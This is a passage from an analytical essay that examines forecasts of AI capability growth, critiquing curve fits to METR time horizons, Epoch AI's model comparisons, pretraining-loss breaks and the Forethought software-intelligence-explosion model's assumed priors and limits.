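Moss compared the curves by estimating how well each would predict a result left out of the fit. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the left-out results, so higher is better. The four curves' scores differ by at most about six points. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, are all 0.067.

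Six points would be odds of about 400 to 1 if they were a plain likelihood ratio, but the score is a noisy estimate. It may also be a weak test of the trend. If the calculation leaves out one task result at a time, as is usual, the AI's other results still indicate its ability, so the curve over release dates hardly affects the prediction. The curves would then probably score nearly the same even if one were badly wrong about the next year. Leaving out all results from the latest AI systems would be a harder test.

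The saturating curve's "almost never" result needs the same caution. Early data barely constrain the ceiling, so if a saturating curve fits as well as an exponential and yet stays below one month, its low ceiling probably comes from its prior. With a prior that allowed much higher ceilings, the same kind of curve could pass one month on nearly the same date as the linear one.

### A singularity date that stayed where it started

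Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior.

This happens when the likelihood is about equal for every date the prior allows. For example, suppose the horizon is proportional to 1 ÷ (t* − t)ᵐ, where t* is the singularity date, and that it has doubled every 4.3 months on average over a two-year record. For each t*, some value of m makes the curve match the start and end of the record exactly.

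| Singularity after the latest measurement | Middle of the record, compared with an exponential | Growth over the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 22% lower | 4,100-fold |
| 5 years | 15% lower | 360-fold |
| 10 years | 8% lower | 110-fold |
| Never | the same | 48-fold |

A single horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two, so differences of 8 to 22% in the middle of the record are very hard to see. The forecasts for two years later differ by a factor of 85.

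An unchanged posterior is therefore not evidence for or against a singularity. It means that any forecast from this model only restates the forecaster's prior. But comparing the posterior with the prior shows whether the data are informative only if the prior was wide. Someone who was sure of the date to within a month would also get their prior back, even from very informative data, because the likelihood can hardly vary over so short a range.

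The power law can fit either acceleration or slowing, and its posterior favoured acceleration. But a single jump in the pace, followed by steady growth, can also appear as smooth acceleration in a model that has no jumps.

### The choice of starting date

Thomas Kwa of METR replied to Moss that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the more sharply curved shapes would probably fit the earlier trend badly. He guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. METR had similarly reported in March 2025 that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

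Moss then refitted the curves to all the data. The scores came even closer together, within about three points, but the older systems produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss thought leaving those systems out was acceptable and probably preferable. That is reasonable if the pace really changed, but it also removes the data that most constrains the accelerating curves.

In a comment on the post, Korenblit, a data science student, fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, as the kink suggests. The break came in early 2024, and ability rose nearly eight times as fast after it as before. Korenblit then compared this model with a single line using stacking, which finds the mixture of models that best predicts left-out data. The broken line got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win" because the two models fitted almost equally well.

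Moss wrote that AI coding tools had chosen all the priors, and didn't check how the results would change under others. Moss expected the priors to matter little because there was so much data. That is probably right for task difficulty and the average doubling time, but evidence about the shape of the trend depends on the number of AI systems, not the number of attempts. Nguyen and Fithian count 26 systems in METR's public data as of May 2026. In the singularity model, one feature of the trend had already turned out to come entirely from the prior, so the quadratic's curvature was worth testing under at least one other prior.

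Another reason Moss expected the intervals to be too narrow is that the model treats the human task times as exact. ErnestScribbler later found that including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals for METR's horizons by 14%, which is small compared with the difference between the curves.

The definition of 80% success matters more, but still less than the shape of the curve. Moss notes that it can mean 80% success on a task of typical difficulty for its length or on a randomly chosen task of that length. The second definition gives a much shorter horizon because some tasks are very hard. Moss first wrote that METR's figures followed the typical definition, but withdrew this after METR staff objected. Switching from the first definition to the second delays the 125-year date by 10 months under the quadratic curve and 20 months under the linear one. Switching from the quadratic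 to the linear curve delays it by 34 to 44 months.

### Epoch AI's eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the trend more directly by fitting eight curves to each of four measures of capability: its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks; the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems.

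| Curve | Formula | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | none |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | none |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break | none |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | c ≥ 0 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | c ≥ 0 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | p > 1, t₀ > 0 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | c > 0 |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | t₀ > 0 |

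For METR's data these are curves for the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line already means exponential growth.

Epoch AI scored the curves with expanding-window validation. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to the systems released up to January 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. It then repeated this, adding one system to the fit at a time, until it reached the end of the data. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit's last system. This mimics what a forecaster does, and bending to fit the past improves a curve's score only if the bend continues.

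A single straight line from 2023 onwards fit clearly worse than the best alternatives on three of the four measures. The reasoning split, which has a one-off jump for reasoning models and progress two to three times as fast afterwards, fit best overall. This result held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting systems, the main releases of three large developers or daily values. Epoch AI also dropped observations in turn to check whether the ranking changed. Several accelerating curves came close to the best fit on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

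WeirdML was the only measure on which a single line did best. It gives a system five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

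The validation tests each curve's parameters on data the fit hadn't used, but it can't test the choice of curves that way. Epoch AI chose the curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had appeared in September 2024. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. The split's good score is therefore strong evidence that the pace changed, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the change.

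### No curve that slows smoothly

Five of the eight curves can only accelerate or, at the limit of their constraints, become straight. The split and the piecewise line could turn downwards, but only abruptly. If progress on some measure were slowing gradually, the single line would be among the best fits and the quadratic would end up at its bound, with c equal to zero, just as a doubling-time estimate piles up at the edge of a range that is too narrow. So the WeirdML result is compatible with either steady progress or a mild slowdown.

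The test can show that growth was faster after 2024 than before, but not that the faster pace is holding steady, because none of the candidate curves speeds up and then slows down. *METR Time Horizons* projects growth of that shape, with a return to slower doublings.

In a follow-up with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that had set a record on the ECI. The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier non-reasoning models. A least-squares quadratic fit to the same scores gives a c of 1.3 points per year squared, with a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 4.1. The best estimate is a slight acceleration, but the data are also consistent with a slowdown.

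The straight line, extended to the end of 2027, reaches 184 points. Curves that use the lower and upper ends of the interval for c reach about 176 and 206. On the lower curve, growth at that date would be about half as fast as it is today. Requiring c ≥ 0 excludes every curve below the line, so a reader who saw only the permitted curves would think that all the uncertainty was above it.

### What would separate the shapes

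A longer record improves estimates of curvature even more than estimates of the growth rate. With evenly spaced measurements, information about curvature increases roughly with the fifth power of the record's length, while information about the growth rate increases roughly with the cube. Moss's average dates for the quadratic curve imply that the growth rate rises by about 0.05 doublings per month each year. The next table shows how easily a forecaster could detect that rise with a measurement every two months and a typical error of one doubling.

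| Length of record | Standard error of the yearly rise | A rise of 0.05, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| 3 years | 0.059 | 0.8 |
| 4 years | 0.029 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | 0.016 | 3.1 |

With five years of data, the acceleration would be clear, provided the record contained no sudden breaks. Distinguishing smooth acceleration from a single step would require all five years to come after the step. If the step came during 2024, that means waiting until about 2029, when the quadratic curve is already close to 125 years.

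One more year of data has not shown which curve is right. Moss's dates imply a horizon of roughly 20 hours in November 2026 on the linear curve and roughly 40 on the quadratic. METR reportedly measured a horizon of about a work week that month, which is closer to the quadratic. But a straight line with a doubling time of 3.6 months, just outside Moss's interval of 3.7 to 5.1, would also reach that horizon by then, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

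The one-month horizon will be a better test. If AI systems reach it by the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence against Moss's linear curve, whose interval for that milestone starts in March 2028. METR would need tasks of that length to measure it. The task set behind Moss's analysis had none longer than 30 hours, and only about 5 of its 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them, according to Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR.

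Without such tasks, the latest horizons, which matter most for judging whether the curve is bending, depend on how one analyses the data. In a review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Errors in the human times seem to inflate the horizons of the strongest systems but leave those of systems before Claude Opus 4.5 about the same. Such errors bend the curve upwards and could be mistaken for acceleration.

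The relation between ability and time horizon might also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in step with the logarithm of human time beyond the tasks METR has. If month-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than week-long ones, horizons will rise sharply while ability grows at its old pace, and if they are much harder, horizons will stall. A forecaster could therefore find the right curve for ability and still be wrong about the horizon. Plotting ability itself avoids part of this problem. It would also continue the existing record, because Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, after rescaling, have so far almost matched the logarithms of METR's horizons.

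### Averaging over the curves

A forecaster who can't choose between the curves can give each a weight and average their probabilities. For example, they could treat the time from December 2025 until the horizon reaches 125 years as lognormal under each of Moss's first three curves, with each distribution matched to the intervals above, and assume that the saturating curve never reaches 125 years.

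| Weights | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance by the end of 2033 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear only | under 1% | 99% | July 2032 |
| Quadratic only | 84% | over 99% | December 2029 |
| Linear, quadratic and power law equally | 50% | 99% | end of 2030 |
| All four equally | 38% | 75% | December 2031 |
| One third each to steady, accelerating and saturating growth | 25% | 66% | July 2032 |

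The first two rows give opposite forecasts for 2030, and neither shows much uncertainty. The averages reflect this disagreement better, but they depend on the weights. The last two rows use the same four curves but differ because equal weights count accelerating growth twice, once as a quadratic and once as a power law. Equal weights over Epoch AI's eight curves would favor accelerating growth even more, since five of them accelerate. It is safer to divide the weight among kinds of growth first, then among the formulas within each kind.

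The last row has the same median as the linear curve alone, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is one in four instead of almost zero, and there is a one-in-three chance that arrival never happens. A forecast that includes this possibility has no average arrival date, so it has to use medians or the chance of arrival by a given year.

Moss gives the example of someone who believes in accelerating growth and weights the quadratic and the power law equally. For 80% success on a randomly chosen task, the average date for reaching 125 years is about April 2031. Adding the linear curve with equal weight moves that date to about May 2032.

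Forecasters could use the data to set the weights, as Korenblit did with stacking. The weights then depend on how well each curve predicted results close to those already in the record, where the curves nearly agree. Epoch AI's six-month test has a milder version of the same problem. In the earlier example, a curve with a singularity five years away predicts a horizon only 28% higher than an exponential does six months ahead. A good short-range score is a reason to trust a curve for the next few releases. For a horizon of 125 years, the weights have to come mostly from arguments about what drives the growth, such as whether compute can keep growing and how much AI systems will speed up research.

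## Forecasts for 2026 and a growth rate that changed

Cotra's January 2026 forecast covered less than a year, and Cotra withdrew it after seven weeks. Its 20th percentile was about 15 hours, its median was 24 hours and its 80th percentile was about 40 hours. Growing from 5 hours to 15, 24 or 40 hours in a year requires a doubling time of 7.6, 5.3 or 4 months, respectively. The range therefore included both METR's long-run trend and its faster trend since 2023.

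METR's staff had similar expectations. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the longest measured horizon was still under three hours, they gave, on average, a 68% chance that the record would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. A lognormal distribution with those probabilities has a median of 22 hours and gives a 19% chance of passing 40, almost the same as Cotra's 20%. Only 10 to 12 people answered each question, and they were looking at the same data as Cotra, so the agreement adds little evidence for the forecast. They also gave a roughly 40% chance that METR would no longer report a comparable number.

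In February METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In March Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess for the time horizon was over 100 hours. If the January forecast was roughly lognormal, it implied a chance of just under 1% that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

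The measurement alone didn't justify so large a move. If METR's intervals for the two systems describe normal errors on a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule moves the January median from 24 hours to only about 29. But Cotra also looked at individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and ported a large game, projects that would take people weeks or months.

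METR reportedly measured a work week for GPT-6 Astra in November. If that means 40 hours, it matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, which implied a one-in-five chance of a result at least that high. Going from 40 hours to 100 would take nearly five months at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, so the March guess now looks too high. Newer systems could still raise the record before the year ends, and METR changed its tasks in between, so neither forecast has been tested cleanly.

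### How old data hold an estimate back

Suppose a quantity doubles every 7 months for five years and then every 4 months for two years. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all seven years of data gives a doubling time of about 6.1 months.

If the measurements are evenly spaced and the faster period makes up a share x of the record, the slope of the line is

old growth rate + (3x² − 2x³) × (new growth rate − old growth rate)

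When the new rate covers two of the seven years of data, it has a weight of only 0.2 in the estimate. After one year, its weight is 0.07. The first measurements after a change lie close to the old line, so they barely tilt it. The faster pace would have to last five and a half years to bring the estimate down to 5 months.

The estimate still looks precise. With a measurement every two months and a typical error of one doubling, its 90% interval is 5.7 to 6.5 months, which excludes both of the quantity's actual doubling times. Widening the prior range for the doubling time wouldn't help. The prior range for changes in the growth rate is too narrow, because fitting a single line assumes that the rate never changes.

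A forecaster can reduce the error by starting from the latest measurement instead of the fitted line. By the end of the seven years, the line is too low by a factor of 2.4. If the line is extended for another year, it is too low by a factor of about five, but a forecast that applies the same slope to the latest measurement is too low by a factor of two. Cotra's January forecast started from the latest measurement.

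According to METR's note on the limits of its method, its original extrapolation used a long-run trend of one doubling every 6 to 7 months, which put a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, it would reach 167 hours in mid-2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and in early 2028 even if the doubling time returned to 7 months.

### A breakpoint, a recent window or a drifting rate

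A forecaster who suspects the growth rate has changed can fit two lines that meet at a breakpoint, use only a recent window of data, or let the rate drift by a small random amount each month. The table applies these methods to the seven-year example, with measurement errors that cancel. "Drift" is the typical change in the growth rate over a year, in doublings per month.

| Method | Doubling time | 90% interval | Forecast two years ahead ÷ true level | 90% range of the forecast |
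|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line, all data | 6.1 months | 5.7 to 6.5 | 0.10 | factor of 1.6 either way |
| Last three years | 4.5 months | 3.9 to 5.4 | 0.5 | factor of 2.8 |
| Last two years | 4.0 months | 3.2 to 5.3 | 1 | factor of 4.7 |
| Breakpoint at the right date | 4.0 months | 3.4 to 4.9 | 1 | factor of 3.5 |
| Drift of 0.02 | 5.0 months | 4.1 to 6.4 | 0.3 | factor of 3.4 |
| Drift of 0.05 | 4.3 months | 3.1 to 6.9 | 0.6 | factor of 9.5 |

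The two-year window gives the right answer because it happens to begin when the pace changed. A one-year window would also give a doubling time of 4 months, but with an interval of 2.5 to 10.6 months, which is too wide to be much use. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 so far. A forecaster choosing among those windows in August 2025 could have expected between 3.3-fold and 6.5-fold growth over the next year.

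A model with one breakpoint keeps the older data, which help fix the level at the moment of the change, so its interval is narrower than that of the two-year window, but the forecaster has to find the date. One year after the change in the example, the data are only about 3 times as probable under two lines with the correct date and slopes as under a single line. After two years, the ratio is about 200. A forecaster who doesn't know the date must spread the prior over many possible dates, which weakens this evidence. The model also rules out a second change, so its forecast range is too narrow if the pace changes again.

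The date of the break can depend on which developer's systems the forecaster follows. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, separates the Epoch Capabilities Index by developer. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but because each was setting the industry's records after its own speed-up, a chart of records could suggest that the whole industry sped up twice. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may just be the same large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later.

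This affects how to read METR's November finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. That was before Anthropic's speed-up, so it would be a mistake to multiply METR's factor of two by the industry's speed-up in 2024. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing research, which would suggest further acceleration, whereas a late switch to reinforcement learning would suggest a one-time increase. Outsiders can't easily determine which explanation is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

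A model with a drifting growth rate needs no break date and allows for further changes. But its forecast is much wider, because a rate that has changed before can change again during the forecast period. The size of the drift is itself a prior range choice. With a drift of 0.02, the model still estimates 5 months two years after the change, and the true level two years later falls just outside its 90% range. With a drift of 0.05, the range includes the true level, but its top is 90 times its bottom. A record with only one change gives little evidence about which drift is right.

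For a one-year forecast, a model with a breakpoint or one fitted only to a recent window is probably the better choice, since the growth rate has less time to change again. For longer forecasts, the wide range from a model with a drifting growth rate better reflects the uncertainty.

### A test that runs out of hard tasks

When capabilities grow faster, models also outgrow the tasks used to measure them sooner. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks estimated to take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but none took longer than 30 hours. A month later, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

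That interval extends a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and 5.5 above it. If one of METR's random resamples leaves out many of the long tasks that the AI failed, few failures remain to lower the success curve, so it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. If an AI solved every task, its horizon could be 60 hours or 6,000. The likelihood would be nearly flat for horizons beyond the hardest tasks, so a forecaster's estimate of the AI's present level would come from the prior on growth.

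Even results on trivial tasks can change the estimate. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons after counting all its attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

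Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 jumped above its trend, while the 80% horizon stayed close to the trend for earlier systems. This suggests part of the jump Cotra reacted to was measurement error.

The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimated lengths are within a factor of 4. These errors inflate the strongest systems' horizons because METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest. Capping every task at 8 hours lowers recent horizons by 10–15%. Adding extra noise to the times and extrapolating back to no noise suggests a reduction of about 30%, but it could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

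The much longer tasks that METR added in November should help distinguish the strongest systems. But paying people to complete long tasks is expensive, and METR already lacked measured human times for most of its longer tasks. Forecasters who combine the November results with older ones could also mistake the effect of the new tasks for a change in the growth rate, unless METR tests the older systems on the new tasks too.

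Cotra notes that a one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually splits into parts that take days or weeks. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then manage much larger projects by dividing them up. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well could take two months. To the extent that it does work, the longest tasks an AI needs to do could take only a few weeks, and a prior range that extends to tasks of many years would put the forecast date far too late.

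### Uncertain levels and uncertain doubling times

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, errors in the human times could shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At a doubling time of 4 months, that shift moves every milestone earlier or later by about five months. A 10% error in the doubling time has a smaller effect at first, but it also grows to about five months after four years.

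The 10% covers only uncertainty in the human times. Using a two-year window instead of one line changed the doubling time in the earlier example from 6.1 months to 4.0. The reanalysis also does not establish whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks appear too short, and the true growth was faster than measured. If the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated, the true growth was slower than measured.

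Using only recent data makes this second kind of bias worse. Suppose the latest system's true horizon is 30% below the measured one, while earlier measurements are right. If the horizon appears to double every 4 months, the true doubling time is 4.4 months over a two-year window and 4.8 months over a one-year window. Over all seven years of the example, the average doubling time changes by only 4%. A forecaster who shortens the window to exclude the old trend relies more heavily on the least reliable measurements.

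### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a measure of progress that doesn't require measuring how long tasks take humans and doesn't run out of hard tasks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a text, then averaging the results. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

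*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, reported the losses of OpenAI's models. These were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same unpublished text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

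Standard scaling laws make this look even more abrupt. They describe loss as

L = E + A ÷ C^α

where C is effective compute, E is a floor that no model can go below, and A and α are constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between L and E shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less and less. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must grow more than 7.1 times as fast. If effective compute had been growing threefold a year, it would now have to grow more than 2,400-fold. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold, the new rate would be at least 18-fold, which is fast but conceivable.

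This supports the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at about the time of the breakpoint. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim that it is certainly right. If it is right, the slow period was the unusual one. Together, the two fitted lines fall by about 0.19 in four years, or 0.047 a year, so the recent pace is only 3.3 times the average for the whole record.

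The measurements could also exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens were 5% longer on average, the loss per token would rise by about 5% with no change in the model's ability, which would hide two years of progress at the earlier pace. The test text is also a small sample, though Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact.

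The table shows how much probability different priors would have given to changes of this size. Each prior is lognormal and centred on no change, with 90% of its probability within the stated factor in either direction.

| Prior range for the change in pace | 3.3-fold or more | 7.1-fold or more |
|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Within a factor of 2 | 0.2% | 1 in 600,000 |
| Within a factor of 4 | 8% | 1% |
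| Within a factor of 10 | 20% | 8% |

A forecaster who had based the range on the twofold speed-ups in earlier capability measures would have almost ruled out the sevenfold change. The April 2025 *AI 2027* model allowed AI help to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 5.5 or 8.5, but only once a superhuman coder existed. Its accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, reaches a sevenfold pace after about 19 doublings. By then, a horizon that started at 15 minutes would be about 50 working years. A prior that allowed a company to stall and then catch up would have done better while using a much smaller range for long-run growth.

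A change in loss doesn't translate directly into a change in time horizons. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while horizons grew from minutes to hours. In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke its trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, the MCI, did not. METR's tentative explanation is that AI models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

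Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 5 months at the pace since February 2026, 15 months at the average pace for the whole record, and nearly three years at the pace before the break. If a model reached 0.70 in the first half of 2027, that would rule out an immediate return to either slower pace, but the model could still be part of the same catch-up.

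## Assumed limits to software progress

If AI systems could do all the research needed to build better AI, progress could continue on a fixed stock of hardware. How far it went would depend on how much more efficient AI software can become. Nobody has observed the limit to these efficiency gains, so forecasters have to assume a range for it.

### The Forethought model

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate a feedback loop in which better software supplies more AI labour, which improves the software further. The simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are each as capable as the researcher and think 30 times as fast. Any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI counts as one doubling of software.

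Each doubling changes the time the next one takes:

next doubling time = present doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The parameter r is the returns to research effort, or how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each software doubling is faster than the last. The parameter p measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work in parallel. To include a limit, Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount after every software doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit.

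| Input | Range | Median | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 | log-uniform |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | log-uniform |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 to 16 | 11 | uniform |
| Gain from parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | log-uniform |

All four ranges have hard bounds. In the simulations, at least three years of progress happen within one year in 57% of cases, and at least ten years in 18%. Davidson and Houlden trust these figures to one significant digit at most.

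They also give about a 60% probability that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up. This comes directly from the prior, since a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 has 58% of its probability above 1.

### Where the bounds come from

The range for the limit starts from a comparison with people. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years of learning, and Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. That leaves four orders of magnitude to gain before software learns as efficiently as people do, which they widen to between two and six. They then list ways to improve on human learning:

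| Improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more training data relative to the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

Together these come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper bound to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. If the factors were independent and log-uniform, their product would have about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 10 orders of magnitude, so lowering the bound matters unless the gains do overlap. Adding the first gap gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden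 count each order of magnitude as a year of progress.

Even the lower bound is far beyond any measured gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or just under three orders of magnitude. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a ceiling of 100,000 times the efficiency of a GPT-6-level system. That is five orders of magnitude, which is below the minimum in the Forethought model, although the two limits are measured from different starting systems.

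Part of the disagreement may be about what the limit applies to. Davidson and Houlden apply it to the extra capability that software could get from a fixed amount of training compute. They expect much less room to cut the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one token.

Davidson and Houlden derived the median for r by repeatedly adjusting one estimate. Epoch AI had found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raised this to 2.8 because efficient training also yields more capable systems, then to 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of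 hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030. The bounds are a factor of three above and below the median.

That last step assumes a limit about 10 orders of magnitude away, with three used up by 2030. If the limit were 6 orders of magnitude away, the same arithmetic would give an r of 0.85, and progress would slow from the start. If it were 16 orders of magnitude away, r would be 1.4. The simulation draws r and the limit independently, so it pairs low limits with high returns more often than the reasoning behind it supports.

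### One run with a low and a high limit

Software had been doubling every three months. At the median values of r, p and the initial speed-up, the first doubling takes an eighth of that time, or 11.4 days. The exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, which makes the second doubling 3.4% shorter, at 11 days.

The limit has to be converted into doublings. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so a year of overall progress corresponds to two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The limits of 6 and 16 years are then 48 and 128 doublings away. (A footnote to their model gives four doublings a year. With that figure, ten years of progress would lie beyond even the highest limit, which contradicts the published 18%.)

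With the low limit, r falls by 0.025 per doubling and reaches 1 after 8 doublings, when a doubling takes 9.7 days. With the high limit, r falls by 0.009 per doubling and reaches 1 after 21 doublings, when a doubling takes 7.6 days. Progress slows in both runs after r reaches 1.

| | Low limit | High limit |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after 4 months | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Progress after 1 year | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
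| Progress after 2 years | 4.1 years | 7.3 years |
| Time until software progress is back to its old pace | 1.5 years | 3 years |

The two runs are hard to tell apart for the first four months, although one limit is 10 billion times as high as the other. Neither run gets close to its limit. When the low-limit run returns to its old pace, it is still 17 doublings below its limit, and the last of those doublings would take millions of years. An assumed limit affects this model mainly by reducing returns long before software reaches the limit.

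Repeating the calculation with r at the lower and upper quartiles of its prior shows when the limit matters. The table gives the progress in the first year.

| r at the start | Low limit | High limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 2.1 | 5.6 years | 13.9 years |

If the returns, r, start below 1, progress slows from the beginning and the limit hardly matters. If r starts above 1, progress accelerates until software has covered a share 1 − 1/r of the distance to the limit, which is a sixth for a starting r of 1.2 and about half for 2.1. A more distant limit therefore makes the acceleration last longer. The initial speed-up affects only the timing, so doubling it makes everything happen twice as fast.

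The 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year depends directly on the range assumed for the limit. Ten years of progress is impossible in the 40% of simulations where the limit is less than ten years of progress away. About 30% of the remaining simulations achieve it within one year. With a range of 6 to 12 years, the chance would drop below 10%, and with 6 to 30 years it would be at least 25%.

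Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress won't be 30 times faster over a year without a major paradigm change. None of their simulations could have produced that result, because the prior stops at 16 years of progress. They acknowledge this by noting that such a speed-up would need 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, but the conclusion still depends on their reasons for the upper bound.

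### Two returns instead of one

Tadepalli's model of self-sustaining acceleration doesn't include a software limit. It separates efficiency (the research AI produces per unit of compute) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do).

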